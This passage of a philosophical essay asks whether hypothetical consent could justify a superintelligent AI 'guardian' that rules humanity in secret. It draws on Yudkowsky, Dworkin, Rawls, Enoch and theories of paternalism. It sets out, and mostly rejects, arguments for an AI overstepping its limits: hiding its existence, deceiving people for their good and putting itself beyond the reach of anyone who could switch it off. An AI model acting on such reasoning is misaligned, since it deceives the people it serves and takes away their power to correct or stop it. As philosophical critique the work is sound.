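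He begins with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, because he thinks the diamond is there. It is in box B. Someone who knows this and hands over box A has done what Fred decided but has not helped him, since what Fred would want, his *volition* in Yudkowsky's terms, is box B. The boxes need one corrected fact. To find out what Fred would want from a superintelligence, when he has never heard of computers, an AI would have to predict how years of learning and moral reflection would change him. Yudkowsky describes three ways in which such a prediction can go wrong or lose its connection to the actual Fred:

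- *Spread* is unpredictability, as when Fred might develop in several directions and nobody can tell which.
- *Muddle* is inconsistency, as when Fred would complain whether or not he got a banana.
- *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the predicted wish to Fred as he is now. At short distance he would readily agree once he heard the explanation. At medium distance he would need long education and argument first, and at long distance he would find the wish incomprehensible.

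If the guardian says "people would agree if we told them", it is making a short-distance claim, and the natural way to test it is to tell them. If the guardian means that people would agree after ten years of study, it should say so, and its claim is then about people considerably further from its actual subjects. Yudkowsky allows only short distances when humans make such claims about each other. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it", and nobody should believe a politician who claims to be following Fred's volition while Fred protests. He thinks an AI needs different precautions, because humans are bad at such predictions and too eager to run other people's lives for their own good.

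Yudkowsky suggested combining people's wishes by strength as well as numbers, so that a strong, clear preference of 10% of humanity might counter a slight, muddled preference of 60%. He also suggested that blocking something should take less agreement than bringing something specific about. By the end of the essay, he no longer thought these rules necessarily belonged in the AI's starting design. But they would make a large difference to the 35 if they felt strongly and the 65 only mildly preferred a hidden guardian to none.

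When a questioner worried that 80% of humanity might vote to disenfranchise the other 20%, Yudkowsky admitted that his design did not rule this out. He declined to write in a bill of rights because the programmers would then be imposing their own morality on everyone, and because he expected to get some of the rights wrong. He also preferred to start with a collective decision because it could later hand power to individuals, while a system that began with individual wishes could not become collective. As a safeguard, he suggested a "Last Judge", someone who would look at the predicted outcome before the AI became irreversible and answer only yes or no. If people's wishes did not agree, the AI was supposed to stop and not force an answer.

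Parts of the essay sound like a description of a hidden guardian, but an AI that keeps quiet about its reasons conceals much less than one that keeps its existence secret. Yudkowsky wanted an AI that would "shut up and help". He guessed that people would be worse off if it argued with them or even displayed its reasoning, because they should invent their own philosophies. But he had published the plan for this AI, and he thought that the rules of a good future should be few enough for people to learn and understand. He also meant this first system to find out what people wanted to replace it with, which might be no AI at all.

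Gwern noticed that Yudkowsky's proposal closely resembles full-information accounts and suggested that Sobel's criticism of them might apply to it too. A commenter on the same page answered that Yudkowsky consults hypothetical people to find out which ethical theory to use, whereas the accounts Sobel criticizes use them to define a good life. An imperfect method can still be useful for finding something out. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on AI and human flourishing, treats the proposal as a forerunner but does not assume that human flourishing leads to one coherent endpoint. It aims instead to help many actors with different goals.

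An AI that acted only on people's idealized wishes would deceive them whenever their idealized selves approved. Kazeev and Phan would forbid this by treating honesty as a fixed limit on what an AI may do, however much good a lie would do. They observe that a system judged only by outcomes would learn to deceive people for their own good, for instance by exaggerating how well a treatment works so that patients keep taking it. Under their rule, the guardian could not excuse a lie by predicting that people's idealized selves would approve of it.

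### The guardian as judge in its own case

Once someone has settled whom to ask, what to tell them, how far to idealize them and what to compare, someone must still find out the answer. Under hidden rule, the guardian does this, and it wants the answer to be yes. It would probably also have made the four choices, and it could choose badly without being dishonest. A guardian convinced that disclosure would be a catastrophe might sincerely compare its rule only with having no guardian, and get 65 where another comparison would have given 25.

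The guardian might be extremely good at prediction. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that is 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of humanity would, if fully extrapolated, agree to some proposition, and he thinks predictions about a whole population could be more reliable than predictions about one person. But such a prediction does not identify the roughly one-fifth of humanity who would disagree, and people need some way to check whether the AI's confidence is justified. Yudkowsky's rule was not to trust anything until you see that it works better than you do, so he considered having a judge look at the outcome first. The guardian's subjects cannot appoint such a judge because they do not know there is anything to check.

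The guardian could point to its record of predicting elections or what people will buy. Anyone can check those forecasts once people have voted or bought something. But the prediction that people would accept the guardian if they knew about it can't be checked this way as long as it keeps them from knowing.

The guardian could test its predictions on a limited scale by writing them down, revealing itself to a few thousand people chosen at random, and letting them compare their answers with what it had predicted. If the predictions were right, that would be evidence, at least for those people. But if the people resembled the 100 in the example, about a third of them would want no guardian at all, and they would now know that they had one. The guardian would have to let them tell everyone else or find a way to keep them quiet.

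## What hypothetical consent can justify and what it cannot

Suppose the guardian has settled these questions honestly, and a particular woman would agree to its hidden rule if she knew everything relevant. Nobody has asked her, and she does not know there is anything to ask about. It is not obvious what her hypothetical agreement allows the guardian to do to her, and some philosophers think it allows nothing.

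### No contract at all

Ronald Dworkin's *The Original Position* (1973) gives the best-known statement of the view that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all". If the players of a game agree on a rule beforehand, their agreement is itself a reason to enforce it, even against a player who misjudged his own interests in agreeing. If they merely would have agreed, their reasons for agreeing may make the rule fair, but the hypothetical agreement adds nothing to those reasons.

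Suppose two people playing poker discover in the middle of a hand that the deck is a card short. One proposes throwing in the hand, but the other refuses because he is about to win. The first player can say, "You would have agreed to this if we had discussed it before we started." Dworkin sees this as just a vivid way of saying that throwing in the hand is obviously fair. If the second player can rebut the claim about fairness, he does not also have to excuse breaking an agreement, because he never made one.

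That a person would have agreed to something isn't always a sign that it is fair. A player might have accepted a rule only because he badly wanted a game and his opponent insisted on it. He can admit that he would have agreed and still say he is lucky nobody proposed the rule. Similarly, people might agree to a guardian because they would be afraid to refuse anything so powerful, and their agreement would then be no evidence in its favour.

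Dworkin was writing about John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Rawls imagined people choosing principles for their society in an *original position*, where they temporarily do not know their own talents, tastes or ambitions. He argued that they would choose two principles, roughly that everyone must have as much political liberty as all can have equally, and that inequalities must benefit the worst-off. Dworkin grants this but asks why it should matter to people who do know their talents. Caution is sensible for someone who may turn out to be badly off, just as it may be sensible to sell a ticket on a longshot before the race for twice what it cost. But it does not follow that someone may take the ticket for that sum when the horse is about to win.

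Dworkin argues that ignorance changes what is in people's interest as well as stopping them from bargaining for unfair advantages. A defender of Rawls could say that it does only the second. But people who know their talents may reasonably prefer less cautious principles unless those principles are plainly unfair, in which case we can reject them without imagining a contract. Dworkin thought the contract was a halfway point in an argument that began with everyone's right to equal concern and respect in the design of the institutions that govern them. He did not conclude that Rawls's principles were wrong.

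The guardian's claim differs from Rawls's in a way that helps it, because the woman is supposed to agree when she knows more than she does now. In another of Dworkin's examples, a man would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday, but learns on Tuesday that it is valuable. No court should make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday, since he would have agreed when he knew less. Dworkin himself allows that a doctor who finds a man unconscious and bleeding may rely on the fact that he would accept a transfusion, even if the man later undergoes a religious conversion and condemns the doctor. The man was already disposed to accept the transfusion when the doctor acted, so he lost nothing by not being consulted.

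The woman seems closer to the bleeding man than to the owner of the painting, but her case differs from his. The bleeding man already wants to live, and the doctor only has to act on that. The woman wants peace and good health, but she has no attitude yet to being ruled in secret, and she would have to learn about the guardian before she could form one.

The guardian also cannot rely on Dworkin's repaired version of Rawls's theory, which requires a theory of justice to work as a programme that officials can make public, so that people can test and debate what is done to them. Dworkin considers a government that achieves its aims only because the population misunderstands them, and he rules out any theory that depends on such deception.

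### Will and reason

Jeremy Waldron (1987), in *Theoretical Foundations of Liberalism*, distinguished two ways consent can matter. It can show that a person's will is engaged or that she has good reasons to accept something. When we ask what people would accept instead of what they do accept, he wrote, "we shift our emphasis away from the will" and towards their reasons.

Enoch turns this into a dilemma. If the woman's hypothetical consent is supposed to matter because it engages her will, it fails, because she has not willed anything. If it matters because of her reasons, we could apparently cite the reasons and leave the consent out. He sets out the second difficulty as what he calls the Transitivity Argument. Applied to a patient who needs a transfusion, it goes like this:

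1. The transfusion is permissible in virtue of the fact that she would consent to it.
2. She would consent in virtue of certain underlying reasons, such as her wish to go on living.
3. "In virtue of" is transitive, so if A holds in virtue of B, and B in virtue of C, then A holds in virtue of C.
4. Therefore the transfusion is permissible in virtue of the underlying reasons.
5. Therefore her hypothetical consent does no work in justifying it.

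Premise 2 is hard to deny. We choose the hypothetical situation in which she is awake and informed because she would respond better to such reasons in it. Premise 3 may fail if "in virtue of" means different things in premises 1 and 2. A bad motive can cause someone to consent without being a good reason to consent, and then premise 2 is about causes while premise 1 is about justification. Enoch thinks this problem does not arise in the political case, since a person who would consent *if rational* would do so for good reasons. He therefore accepts the argument through step 4 but denies that step 5 follows.

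His reply comes from the philosophy of science. Several different physical structures can make a substance soluble in water. If a biological process requires only that the substance dissolve, its solubility explains the process better than its particular structure does, even though it dissolves because of that structure. Similarly, the patient might consent because she fears death, because she loves her family, or because she wants to finish a philosophy paper. If the doctor may go ahead in all these cases but not when she would refuse, then her hypothetical consent, rather than her reason for giving it, makes the transfusion permissible. Actual consent works the same way, since a hairdresser doesn't need to know why a customer wants a haircut.

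How well the reply works depends on the conditions we imagine. It works well for "if she were conscious" or "if he knew about the bridge", since we do not care why the traveller would turn back. It works less well for "if she were rational", because deciding what a rational person would choose may already involve deciding which reasons are good. The guardian appeals to what informed people would say, so its argument may seem safe from this problem.

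If the guardian rules people who would refuse exactly as it rules everyone else, hypothetical consent makes no difference to what it does. The only justification for its rule is then the wars it prevents and the lives it lengthens, and it ought to defend its rule on those grounds. It could still use predicted consent as evidence that its rule is good. Enoch compares this with asking "What would Jesus do?", which people can use to find out what is right without supposing that the answer makes it right. But a guardian that uses consent only as evidence is still justifying its rule by its results.

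### Using hypothetical consent to test rules

Some defenders of hypothetical consent reply that the critics misunderstand its purpose. Stark (2000), in *Hypothetical Consent and Justification*, accepts that hypothetical contracts do not bind anyone, a complaint she calls the "standard indictment". She thinks that hypothetical consent shows which principles are just, and that the duty to comply with them comes from elsewhere. For Rawls, it comes from a natural duty to support just institutions.

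On Rawls's view, principles are just because people in the original position would choose them. Stark also thinks that critics often get this backwards and assume that people would choose the principles because they are just. On Rawls's view, there is no prior fact about justice to support the Transitivity Argument.

In her earlier paper, Stark illustrates this with the card game Hearts. Many players forbid playing a heart on the first trick, so that nobody loses a hand purely through the luck of the deal. She says this rule is reasonable because ideal players, who want an interesting game of skill, would choose it. In her view, card games have no standard of reasonableness apart from what such players would want. She admits that the parallel argument about politics works only if neither God nor nature supplies an independent standard of justice. Anyone who believes in such a standard can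 still say that it, rather than hypothetical consent, provides the justification.

Even if Stark is right, her view gives the guardian little support. She holds that only actual consent licenses coercion. If a man weeds my garden without asking and demands $25, he has no right to take the money from me, even if I would have agreed to pay him that much. Hypothetical consent can show that people have reason to follow a principle of their own accord. But the woman cannot choose to follow the guardian's principles, because she has never heard of them.

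Fox (2014), in *Party to the Hypothetical Contract*, argues that hypothetical consent can bind people. Fox ties it to a person's practical identity, roughly the commitments through which she understands herself. Showing her that she would consent to a principle invites her to think less of herself if she breaks it. This might explain how people can be bound by agreements they never made, but someone must first present the principle to them.

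Hill (2001), in *Hypothetical Consent in Kantian Constructivism*, uses hypothetical agreement to assess practices. Practices such as lending and medicine already determine when people need one another's consent, so the argument "he consented, therefore it is permissible" is only as good as the practice it relies on. To judge the practice, a Kantian can ask what laws perfectly rational and informed legislators would will for everyone. Hypothetical agreement used in this way helps to determine when we need people's actual consent, but does not replace it.

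In the guardian's case, such legislators would have to decide whether to let anyone with enough power rule in secret when confident that the subjects would approve. The permission would cover every being that might use it, including those whose confidence is misplaced, and the subjects of a mistaken ruler could not correct it. That seems a strong reason to refuse.

Hill also discusses Kant's example of a man who borrows money by falsely promising to repay it. The lender hands over the money because he expects it back, so he cannot share the borrower's aim of keeping it. He might have given the money as a gift if asked honestly, but the borrower has still tricked him into a loan. Someone who goes along with the guardian's arrangements because she thinks she and her neighbours made them is in much the same position as the lender.

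According to Enoch, Arthur Kuflik replied to the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson that hypothetical consent can matter morally even if it is neither necessary nor sufficient to make anything permissible. Enoch agrees, and uses boxing as an example. Someone who thinks boxing is wrong may still think that punching a willing opponent is less wrong than punching someone who never agreed to fight. A guardian whose rule people would have welcomed may likewise wrong them less than one whose rule they would have hated.

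Kuflik also connects hypothetical consent with respect for autonomy. Enoch thinks this leaves out the obvious difficulty of explaining how anyone can respect a person's authority over a decision by following one she never made.

### When refusing would be wrong

Normative consent, Estlund's proposal that a wrongful refusal has no effect, suits a hidden guardian because it does not require asking anyone. In *Political Authority and the Tyranny of Non-Consent*, Estlund (2005) defends this feature by arguing that being asked would give a person only a morally trivial choice.

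In "Oh, But You Should Have" (2009), Gopal Sreenivasan criticized normative consent along the lines of the Transitivity Argument. If certain facts make it wrong to refuse an authority, those facts seem to justify the authority without the consent that a person ought to have given.

Estlund anticipated this kind of objection. He imagines a driver who asks a passenger to follow reasonable instructions about looking after the car. Refusing would be wrong, perhaps simply because it would be very rude. The driver's authority comes from the wrongness of refusing, not directly from the rudeness. Estlund therefore denies that justification is always transitive, as the Transitivity Argument requires. Enoch still thinks normative consent is especially vulnerable to that argument, because asking what a person ought to accept is already asking about reasons.

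Another problem, which Frank presents in *Against Normative Consent* (2016), is that a person who already has a duty not to kill her neighbour doesn't need a further duty to consent not to kill him. If her duty is less specific, such as to lend her neighbours one of her garden tools each month, she has to agree to something, but she may choose whether to lend the hedge trimmer or the rake. A duty to accept some protection against nuclear war would probably leave a similar choice. People might fulfil it with a treaty, or with a guardian that ruled openly.

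Even if normative consent survives these criticisms, it does not give the guardian the permission needed to interfere with people or their property. Estlund says that voiding a person's refusal of authority puts them under a duty to obey, but that it "does not permit anyone to do anything". He has to limit which refusals are void, because wrongful refusals often remain valid. If a friend has lent me her car several times, I may be wrong to refuse her mine for a trip to the cinema, but she still may not take it. But a man who never lets his roommate play the stereo eventually loses his power to forbid it. Estlund is not sure which wrongful refusals are void. He suggests that it may matter whether voiding the refusal would let others interfere with someone's person or property, as the guardian wants to do.

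### Five patients

Enoch thinks that whether hypothetical consent can replace actual consent depends on the case. His test for when a theory may replace something actual with something hypothetical is to ask why the actual thing mattered. A thirsty woman wants water to relieve her thirst, and water that would have been there had things gone differently doesn't relieve it. But a philosopher who starts by saying that red things are those that look red can perhaps move to how they would look to normal observers in good light, unless the point was to tie colour to actual observers. For consent, the test is to ask why people need it in a particular case and whether hypothetical consent would serve the same purpose.

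Enoch then compares five patients who need blood. Two are the unconscious Christian Scientist and the unconscious man who is terrified of needles. Two others are conscious and refuse, one out of faith and the other out of fear. The fifth is unconscious and would gladly accept. Enoch thinks the doctor may treat the fifth patient and the unconscious man who fears needles. He is less certain about the others, but he is confident that overriding a patient's faith is worse than overriding a patient's fear, whether or not the patient is conscious.

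Enoch explains the difference between the two patients by the depth of the Christian Scientist's commitment. He borrows Harry Frankfurt's idea of higher-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires. The frightened man wants to avoid the needle, but he may also want to be rid of that desire, or at least not to act on it. The Christian Scientist wants to have her desire to refuse the transfusion. Her refusal is part of who she takes herself to be, so overriding it attacks her self. The patients' feelings afterwards do not explain the difference, because she might be perfectly happy to have survived if her religion forbids the transfusion without treating survival as bad.

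Enoch also discusses deception, which is especially relevant to a hidden ruler. Suppose both patients would be upset to learn of a transfusion they received while unconscious. Enoch thinks hiding it from the frightened man is much less of a problem than hiding it from the Christian Scientist. If he is right, the guardian's secrecy may be a minor matter for someone with a phobia of machines, but a grave one for someone who believes that human beings should govern themselves.

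The frightened man would refuse if he woke up, yet Enoch allows the transfusion, so perhaps only deep commitments matter and hypothetical consent does not. Enoch replies that commitments to quite different religions would have the same effect, and what they share is that the patient would act on them in suitable conditions. He also considers a weak-willed Christian Scientist, who believes sincerely but would beg for blood if he were awake. His case seems to differ from both a firm believer's and an unbeliever's, so what he would say appears to matter too. Enoch hardly minds which description is right. The distinction matters more for the guardian, because a survey could support "people would say yes" without supporting "this fits what people care about most".

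### Who has the last say

The examples so far have been about *nonalienation*, Enoch's term for living by one's own deep commitments. He thinks autonomy also includes *sovereignty*, or having the last say. In his example, a father at dinner asks for the salt, and his daughter holds on to it because she is worried about his health. He is touched, but he insists. If she still refuses, she fails to respect his autonomy because the decision is his, even though nothing he deeply cares about depends on salting his food. Stopping him for his own good is paternalism, which Gerald Dworkin thought rational people might accept in advance within limits.

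The two concerns account for the differences between the patients:

| Patient | Attitude to the transfusion | What treatment would threaten |
|---|---|---|
| Unconscious, no objection | Would accept | Neither |
| Unconscious, fears needles | Would refuse from fear | Neither |
| Unconscious Christian Scientist | Would refuse on religious grounds | Nonalienation |
| Conscious, fears needles | Refuses from fear | Sovereignty |
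| Conscious Christian Scientist | Refuses on religious grounds | Both |

Hypothetical consent can sometimes serve nonalienation, because doing what a person would want, given her deep commitments, is a way of respecting those commitments. It cannot serve sovereignty, because once a person has made a decision that is hers to make, what she would have decided in other circumstances is irrelevant. Enoch thinks this is why, when a person has refused sex, nobody can justify having sex with them on the grounds that they would have agreed if they had been calmer or better informed.

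Enoch thinks both concerns matter in politics, and he is especially confident about sovereignty, because politics is partly about who gets to decide. Suppose two citizens reach an impasse and one forces a policy on the other. Enoch finds it ludicrous for the winner to say that the loser's freedom is intact because the policy fits the loser's deeper commitments. He concedes that fitting everyone's deeper commitments would count in favour of a political arrangement. But a dictatorship that achieved this without giving the governed any say would still be a dictatorship. He concludes that accounts of legitimate political authority based on hypothetical consent are "hopeless". The dictatorship he describes is much like the guardian's rule, except that its subjects know about it.

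The word may be too strong. One reply open to the guardian is that no citizen of a democracy has the last say either. That is true, so political sovereignty must mean having a share in the decision, which even an outvoted citizen has had. The guardian's subjects also vote, but their votes give them no share in decisions the guardian has already made.

The guardian could also point out that sovereignty disappears from the table once the patient is unconscious, apparently because an unconscious patient is not deciding anything. The subjects of hidden rule have not decided anything about that rule, but they have decided a great deal else, such as whom to elect and which jobs to apply for. If the daughter passes the salt without protest, but has filled the shaker with a substitute that her father uses without noticing, she has overridden his decision just as much as if she had refused him, and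 he has also lost the chance to insist. If she had instead cooked with less salt before he expressed a view, he would have much less to complain about. The guardian has a stronger case where nobody has made a decision and people can still make one.

Enoch allows that sovereignty may sometimes leave room for gentle correction. For example, a copyist who fixes an apparent slip in a composer's score may be respecting her sovereignty as well as her deeper aims. If she insists that it is not a mistake, the copyist might still have reasons to change it, but respect for her sovereignty can't be one of them. A guardian that quietly repaired a faulty vote-counting machine would resemble the copyist who fixes a slip, while one that changed the winner because voters had chosen badly would resemble the copyist who overrules the composer.

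Enoch leaves open whether sovereignty is valuable in itself, which gives the guardian its most promising reply. Sovereignty may matter only because people usually live closer to their own commitments when they make their own decisions. Other people are bad at judging what someone deeply cares about, and Enoch notes that we may not want a state to try. But a guardian with almost unlimited knowledge might judge this well, and then the usual reason for letting people decide would be weaker.

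Hypothetical consent would still fail to justify secret rule over some people, because deciding for themselves is one of the things they care about most deeply. Enoch observes something similar about sex, where many of our deepest commitments concern the importance of having the last say. Secret rule would alienate someone who feels this way about politics, however well it suited them otherwise. The case for ruling someone secretly would be stronger if they had no such commitment and wanted only a quiet life, but it would depend on sovereignty having no value of its own, and nobody should be confident about that.

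### Interfering without asking for obedience

The guardian might complain that most of these objections are about obedience, when it gives no orders and needs only permission to interfere.

This somewhat weakens Ronald Dworkin's objection. If a ruler does not claim that the governed have a duty to obey, it does not matter to his case that a hypothetical contract creates no such duty. The transfusion that Dworkin accepts is also a case of permission, since the doctor needs to act on the patient but does not need his obedience. But the painting example concerns permission too. Dworkin argues that even if the owner would have sold the painting on Monday, that does not justify using force against him on Wednesday. The guardian cannot avoid this objection by promising not to give the owner any orders.

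In "Authority and Justification" (1985), Joseph Raz criticized the idea that a government has authority whenever it is justified in using force. To protect the public, someone may be justified in knocking out and locking up people who have a dangerous disease, without having any authority over them. Exercising authority involves calling on people to comply, which makes sense only if they have a duty to do so.

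By this standard, a guardian that gives up any claim to obedience also gives up its claim to authority. Like the person who locks up the sick, it needs the same kind of justification as anyone who restrains or deceives other people. Locking up the sick may be justified because they endanger others, and that justification doesn't depend on claiming that they would have agreed.

The guardian has therefore exchanged one difficulty for another. Estlund relaxes the consent requirement for a duty to obey, but suspects that even a wrongful refusal to consent protects a person's body and property from interference. Stark lets hypothetical consent support principles of justice, but not coercion. The guardian instead needs a theory that relaxes the consent requirement for interference and doesn't address obedience.

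The woman would also remain free to switch the guardian off, but she cannot do so while she doesn't know that it exists. Concealment is therefore a further interference, and the guardian must justify it separately from its good works.

The guardian may still have permission for some isolated acts. Suppose a software fault is about to launch a missile that nobody has decided to fire, and there are only seconds to stop it. The guardian can disable the missile for much the same reason that the bystander can hold back the traveller at the unstable bridge. Almost everyone would want this, whatever their other commitments, and it overrides nobody's decision. Medicine allows similar acts in emergencies, within limits. But the bystander's permission lasts only until the interpreter arrives. Being right about the bridge does not entitle him to keep directing the traveller's life, and once the traveller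 is safe he has no excuse for hiding why he grabbed him.

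## The argument that informed people would choose to be kept ignorant

The guardian has to justify its secrecy separately from the good it does, and the most ambitious justification is that people would choose the secrecy for themselves. A smoker who wants to quit may ask a friend to hide the cigarettes. Perhaps informed people would likewise ask the guardian to hide itself from them. This argument builds on the work of Gerald Dworkin (not Ronald Dworkin, who denied that a hypothetical contract is a contract).

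### Insurance against one's own weakness

Gerald Dworkin's *Paternalism* (1971) asks when a society may coerce people for their own good, for instance by making motorcyclists wear helmets. Dworkin thinks only consent can distinguish the justified cases. Odysseus actually consents when he orders his men to tie him to the mast and ignore his later pleas, because he knows what the Sirens' song will do to him. Most motorcyclists never asked for a helmet law. But everyone knows that people are sometimes irrational, weak-willed or ignorant, so Dworkin thinks it prudent to take out "social insurance policies". People do this by consenting to a system of elected government that may protect them from themselves in certain limited ways, and we work out the limits by asking what fully rational people would accept.

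He thinks they would accept some protection against decisions that are dangerous, far-reaching and irreversible, such as taking an addictive drug, and against decisions made under extreme pressure. He suggests an enforced waiting period for suicide, not a ban. He thinks they might also accept protection where people know about a danger but do not take it seriously enough, like a smoker who discounts an illness because it is decades away.

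Rawls reaches a similar view in the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice* (1999). People in his original position know that they might be unable to look after themselves, so they authorize others to do for them what they would do if they were rational. But he allows this only when someone's reason or will has evidently failed, and the helpers must follow that person's lasting aims as far as they know them. The person's later acceptance of the result is not enough. Rawls imagines a psychological process that converts two people to each other's religion against their wishes. He thinks nobody may subject them to this process, even though both end up sincerely holding their new beliefs.

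The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler defend a milder paternalism. They favour *nudges*, which steer people but leave them free to choose otherwise, such as automatic enrolment in a pension plan that employees may leave. A nudge should make people better off "as judged by themselves", a standard that Sunstein (2017) explains in *'Better Off, As Judged By Themselves'*. He compares a good nudge to a GPS device, which is meant to find a better route than the driver would, while the driver chooses the destination. A guardian could say that it too only finds the route to things people already want, such as peace and health.

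Whether people want such help is partly an empirical question. When Sunstein asked about 200 people online whether they had any issue with self-control, 70% said yes. The economist Robert Sugden, in his 2017 reply to Sunstein, objects that the question was very easy to say yes to, and that the survey's opening words, "Many people believe", were themselves a nudge. He would rather count how many people use tools to restrain themselves. A British betting firm with 2.7 million online users offered a button that locked gamblers out of their accounts, and gamblers used it to lock about 3,000 accounts a week. Many more people seem to admit to a weakness than to ask for restraint, and the gamblers who did ask knew what the button would do.

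### Extending the policy to ignorance

The guardian's supporters could extend the insurance argument as follows.

1. The guardian's protection works only if people do not know about it.
2. The protection is worth more to people than the knowledge they would give up.
3. Rational people choose what is worth more to them.
4. So rational people would choose to be protected and not to know.

The argument is appealing. Suppose two governments have repeatedly come close to war, and each time their negotiators have found a compromise that the guardian had secretly made possible. If the negotiators knew about the guardian, they might stop trying. A mother whose son would have had to fight could reasonably accept not knowing why he didn't. The secrecy would then be part of what she had chosen. It might not even be paternalism, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses that word only for treatment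 the person would prefer not to receive.

Gerald Dworkin's essay supports this extension less than one might expect. He does not count truth-in-advertising laws as paternalistic, because they only supply information that rational people presumably want so they can decide wisely. He recommends education and warnings for a smoker who doesn't know that smoking shortens life. In both cases he treats ignorance as a problem to remedy, whereas the guardian wants people to accept it in exchange for their insurance.

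### Does the protection depend on secrecy?

The guardian might have several reasons to avoid disclosure. Hostile groups that understood its methods might find ways around them. Governments that knew no nuclear missile would ever launch might start more conventional wars. Many people might give up on politics if they learned that something else was deciding the outcome.

The worry about hostile groups is a reason to hide the guardian's methods, but that can be done without hiding that the guardian exists. Tax authorities, for example, make it public that they carry out audits but don't say whom they will audit next. *Nudging Within Political Liberalism* defends a similar arrangement for nudges, in which a government publicly justifies a policy but does not have to disclose each use of it.

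The other two worries are reasons to hide the guardian's existence, but they suggest only that an open guardian would do less good. It could still disable a missile even if everyone knew it could. Suppose a hidden guardian would prevent ten wars in a century and an open one would prevent seven. Keeping people ignorant would then prevent three more wars. The right comparison in Premise 2 is therefore between knowing about the guardian and preventing those three wars, but the argument seems strong largely because it leads us to compare knowing with preventing all ten.

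Premise 1 is most plausible for protection that works through people's beliefs, such as protection that keeps negotiators trying. Even in these cases, people might need to be ignorant only for a while. The negotiators could learn the truth once the treaty had held for twenty years, though later negotiators would then know what to expect.

The guardian would also have to show that premise 1 is true. Dworkin puts a heavy burden of proof on the authorities, who must raise the question themselves and produce strong evidence of the harm they want to prevent. If they can achieve the same end without restricting liberty, they must do so, even at great expense or inconvenience. A hidden guardian cannot present its evidence to the people it rules, and an open guardian that worked harder might be the kind of inconvenient alternative Dworkin has in mind.

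A paternalist could answer that rational people would waive the burden of proof where meeting it would destroy the protection. But Dworkin wanted firm limits because his insurance policy is close to a blank check and lawmakers can be ignorant, malicious or stupid. A perfect guardian would have none of these faults, but people deciding whether to waive the limits could not tell it from a flawed one, so they would in effect be waiving the limits for both.

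The defenders of nudging don't go this far either. Sunstein says nudges are generally transparent. In *Nudge*, Thaler and Sunstein adopt Rawls's publicity principle, which rules out any policy that a government could not or would not openly justify to the people it governs. The guardian's rule fails this test because the guardian is unwilling to justify it openly, though it may be able to. Even willingness might not be enough, since *Nudge and the Manipulation of Choice* argues that a nudge can satisfy the principle and still be unacceptable.

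### What the knowledge is worth

The value of knowing about the guardian depends on what people would do with the knowledge and how much they care about the truth. Dworkin notes that a seat belt takes almost nothing away from driving, while a ban on mountaineering can take away something central to a person's life. Someone who pays little attention to politics may likewise lose almost nothing by not knowing about the guardian. But suppose a woman has campaigned for thirty years for a treaty that the guardian had already decided to bring about. She is free to campaign, but because she does not know about the guardian, she does not know that her campaign makes no difference.

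Suppose the campaigner says she would accept a somewhat higher risk of war to know who governs her. The paternalist may call this irrational. Dworkin distinguishes a man who jumps from a window because he wrongly believes he will float upwards from a driver who understands the risks but thinks a seat belt is not worth the trouble. He is inclined to call the driver irrational too, but he says we are more reluctant to accept interference when the disagreement is about values. He also warns that an argument about what is rational can really be an argument about values. Like the driver, the campaigner is not wrong about any fact. Studies of what people want to know may show how common her attitude is, but they cannot show that it is mistaken.

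Rawls's limits seem to protect her as well. According to Mandle and Reidy's *Paternalism* (2015), he lets others intervene when a temporary lapse of judgment would make someone permanently lose an important good, but not when a mature person of sound mind is acting on settled convictions.

Choosing permanent ignorance is also the kind of decision that Dworkin's insurance was meant to guard against, because it is far-reaching, potentially dangerous and very hard to reverse. John Stuart Mill, otherwise a firm opponent of paternalism, would not let people sell themselves into slavery, because they would give up all later use of their freedom. Dworkin takes from this the narrow principle that paternalism can be justified when it preserves a wider range of freedom for the person concerned. Someone who agrees never to find out about the guardian also gives up the chance to reconsider. The paternalist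 has a good answer in extreme cases, because people killed in a nuclear war lose that chance too. But that answer supports secrecy only where secrecy prevents the war, and it does not justify a secret guardian that also manages people's careers.

### Not knowing a fact and not knowing who is steering

An opponent may object that people who do not know about the guardian cannot run their own lives. Taylor (2024), in *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance*, denies that ignorance alone has this effect. He describes Seamus, a Scot who knows raccoons only from cartoons and thinks they are a few inches long. When Seamus meets ordinary raccoons in America, he calls the police to report monsters. He is wrong about raccoons, but the decision to call is entirely his own. Taylor argues that Seamus's self-direction must depend on facts about Seamus, not on the size of raccoons. If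 missing information always reduced autonomy, people would be fully autonomous only when they happened to choose the best option.

White (2013) wrote *Understanding the Relationship Between Autonomy and Informed Consent* in reply to an earlier paper by Taylor, but her argument also applies here. She compares running one's life to steering a ship. Someone who keeps a map from the captain may not have taken the wheel, but handing over the map would help the captain steer. White thinks doctors owe their patients this help because patients depend on them, trust them and often cannot check their work. The guardian's subjects would be in the same position if they knew about it, except that they might not trust it. White answers Taylor's worry about demanding too much by saying that people need to understand only the consequences a reasonable person could foresee.

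Even if Taylor is right, his argument does not help the guardian. He compares three doctors, each of whom prescribes a blood-pressure drug to a patient who refuses anything with sexual side effects. The first knows the drug has them and lies so that the patient will take it. The second sincerely believes it has none. The third knows about them but is too lazy to correct a list of side effects that omits them, and doesn't care what the patient decides. Each patient takes the drug with the same false belief, but Taylor thinks only the lying doctor usurps the patient's autonomy, because only that doctor intends to control the decision. The guardian resembles the lying doctor because it hides the truth to stop people from acting on it.

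Ignorance of a fact therefore differs from ignorance that someone else is steering. A town that does not know it stands on a geological fault may plan badly, but it makes its own plans. If the guardian has arranged who becomes mayor, the townspeople are wrong about whether they chose the mayor at all. They also cannot make allowances for this, as people often can when they know their information is poor, because they take the guardian's influence for their own judgment. (A guardian that stopped an earthquake and otherwise left the town alone would be controlling nobody's decision, so Taylor's test would not condemn it.)

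Taylor also thinks that consent requires more knowledge than autonomy does. He imagines a patient whose religion forbids cutting the skin and who agrees to a lung biopsy because she thinks it only involves a tube down the throat. She made her own decision, but she did not consent to being cut. Likewise, someone who pictures a guardian that prevents wars, and would accept not knowing about it, has not accepted a guardian that also chooses her job.

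### The right to choose badly

According to Dworkin, Mill had two arguments against paternalism. One is that adults usually know their own interests best, so outsiders who interfere will mostly get it wrong. The other is that choosing is valuable in itself, so a person's way of living is best simply "because it is his own mode". The philosopher Joel Feinberg took a related position. Arneson reports in *Mill versus Paternalism* (1980) that Feinberg would let the state stop people from harming themselves only if their choice is substantially nonvoluntary, or temporarily while it finds out whether the choice is voluntary.

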